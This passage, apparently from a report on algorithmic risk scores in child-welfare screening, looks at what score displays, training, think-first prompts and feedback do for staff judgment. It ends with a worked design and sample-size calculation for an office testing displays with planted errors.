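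Any score that staff use with discretion should show the predicted outcome and period. All five Allegheny workers whom Kawakami and colleagues asked agreed that the model predicted a different kind of risk from the one they were judging. Two of them were thinking about a child's safety over the coming days to months, while the model's predictions covered two years. Printing "within two years" beside the score takes almost no effort and would help a new screener understand why a low score doesn't settle whether a child is safe tonight. The label may not change much by itself, since the Colorado teams seem never to have discussed the percentages on their screens.

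A comparison group is harder to get right. Omitting the group can mislead, as the two Static-99R samples showed, but jurors also misread a comparison with the typical offender. An office should test its wording on a few staff before using it.

An error rate adds little to a calibrated probability, because a 14% risk of removal already implies that 86 in 100 children with that score will not be removed. It matters much more for an alert or a "confidence" figure. Baltimore County's staff would have learned more from "fewer than 1 in 100 of our alerts has required a call to the police" than from any explanation of the image. Nobody seems to have tested such a statement with real alerts, and in Green and Chen's experiments no display helped people judge how accurate a model was.

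Staff also seem to find statistical uncertainty less useful than a specific warning. When Kawakami and colleagues drew a probability curve over the score, two workers said they would just use its peak and another expected to be more confused. Workers responded better to a warning that data were missing. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who had a low score because another county had provided the services. With a warning such as "No records from other counties", the screener would have known what to look for.

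That warning is an example of the fourth item, facts the model was not given, which probably has the strongest evidence. Allegheny's staff coped with faulty scores when they had information from outside the tool. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people caught more bad rules when their list included facts the algorithm did not use. But neither study tested a line of text on a caseworker's screen, and such a line can only prompt staff to look at information they can get.

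Reasons are worth including if a worker can check them. Their order may matter too. Zewe reports that the Sibyl team worried staff could give some facts more weight because of their position in the list, so two screeners who sorted the same list differently might reach different conclusions. The team didn't test this, but an office could avoid the problem by keeping the list in the same order for everyone.

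The only things workers need to be told for every kind of task are which actions they may take and how to escalate a case. They must also be free to use these options in practice. Workers in Allegheny County told researchers that the county's performance measures put pressure on them not to disagree with the score "too often". Inviting workers to override a score will achieve little if managers count overrides against them.

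### What training can add

Facts that apply to every score, such as what the model predicts and which records it has no access to, are best taught in training. Allegheny's staff had been trained some years earlier and mostly remembered learning how to run the tool and view the score. Grimon and Mills report that the practice examples in the Colorado trial were instead meant to stop staff from deciding on the score alone.

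The Colorado staff understood the score's limits better, but the two counties used different tools. Neither study compared trained staff with untrained ones, so it is not known how much the training contributed.

Feedback on how cases turned out could teach staff things that a course can't, but they may distrust it. One Allegheny screener keeps a private list of cases to look up later. Two of the six workers asked about feedback didn't want it, partly because they feared that managers would use it against them. They also doubted that a child's later removal was a good measure, because a removal after two years may follow from a parent's death that no screener could have predicted. One supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days.

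General warnings about bias are likely to help less than prompts at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which such prompts improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such prompts on 199 online volunteers. Each volunteer saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and was right about 75% of the time. Some volunteers saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

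The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice after a prompt to think | 57% | 27% |

The prompts cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But when the advice was wrong, people with a prompt still did much worse than people with no AI, and across all meals the prompts made no significant difference. The prompts seem to have made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that when the advice was correct, people who saw it at once were right on about 72% of meals, and people with a prompt on about 67%.

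None of the three prompts was clearly better than the others. The prompts helped people who enjoy mental effort get the whole answer right more often when the AI was wrong, but the improvement among the rest could easily be due to chance. In an office, a prompt could therefore increase the differences between colleagues. Every volunteer who had the AI's advice also had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the prompts would work with a score alone.

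How much a wait slows staff down depends on how long they spend on each case. A 30-second wait would add 5% to 10% to the five to ten minutes that a Colorado team spends on a case. The merchant's fraud analysts spent about 38 seconds on a typical payment, so the same wait could almost double the time per payment unless they used it to read the payment details.

Deciding first is the most attractive of the three options for caseworkers. Allegheny's screeners already gather the records and form a view before they run the tool, so writing down "investigate" or "close" would take seconds. It would also give the county a record of how often the score changes people's minds, which a wait or a button can't provide. For a gun alert, only the reviewers should have an extra step like this, since the people waiting for their answer have nothing to decide yet.

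### A test that an office could run

An office can find out which information helps its own staff by giving them old cases, with names removed, and varying the display. Three versions, or arms, would be enough:

- the score alone
- the score with the proposed explanation
- the score with a placebo explanation made of facts chosen at random from the file

Two workers should judge each case separately. Each worker should use all three displays, with different cases for each, in random order so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same display. Serious cases should be about as common as in real work. Workers should judge some cases again a few weeks later, to show whether they make the same judgment twice.

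The office should also plant errors, for example by showing a 4 where the model gave 17, or by removing an earlier referral from the data used to calculate the score but leaving it in the file. Staff should know that some scores are wrong, but not which ones. A panel of experienced colleagues can decide on a sound decision for each case in advance, using the full file without a score. The office can then count how many planted errors staff catch and how many correct scores they wrongly reject.

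Suppose two workers currently agree on 70% of cases and the office hopes that a new display will raise this to 80%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of independent case pairs needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

A case pair is one case that two workers have judged. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Putting in the numbers gives

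n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

If each reader spends ten minutes on a case, two readers need about 97 hours to review 290 cases in each arm, or 290 hours for all three arms. If one case in six contains a planted error, the readers in each arm have about 97 chances to catch one. About 90 chances per arm are needed to detect an increase in the share caught from 50% to 70%.

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Two workers who think alike will agree on case after case, so their 29th case together adds less information than a first case from two new people. If each pair of workers judges m cases and the results within a pair have a correlation of ρ, the office has to multiply the sample by

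1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 29 cases per pair and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 2.4. The office would need about 700 case pairs in each arm, from 24 pairs of workers instead of 10. Ten pairs of workers could not provide the equivalent of 290 independent cases however many they judged, because the limit is 10 / 0.05 = 200. Having every pair of workers use all three displays recovers much of the lost precision, since the office can then compare each pair's judgments across displays.

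A small office can run the test jointly with neighbouring offices or look only for a larger effect. Detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 85% takes about 120 independent case pairs per arm. The office should choose its main comparison beforehand, ideally the real explanation against the placebo. If agreement rises equally with both, the content of the explanation didn't cause the increase. If agreement rises but staff catch fewer planted errors, the new display has made them more consistent by making them trust the score too much, and the office should not adopt it.
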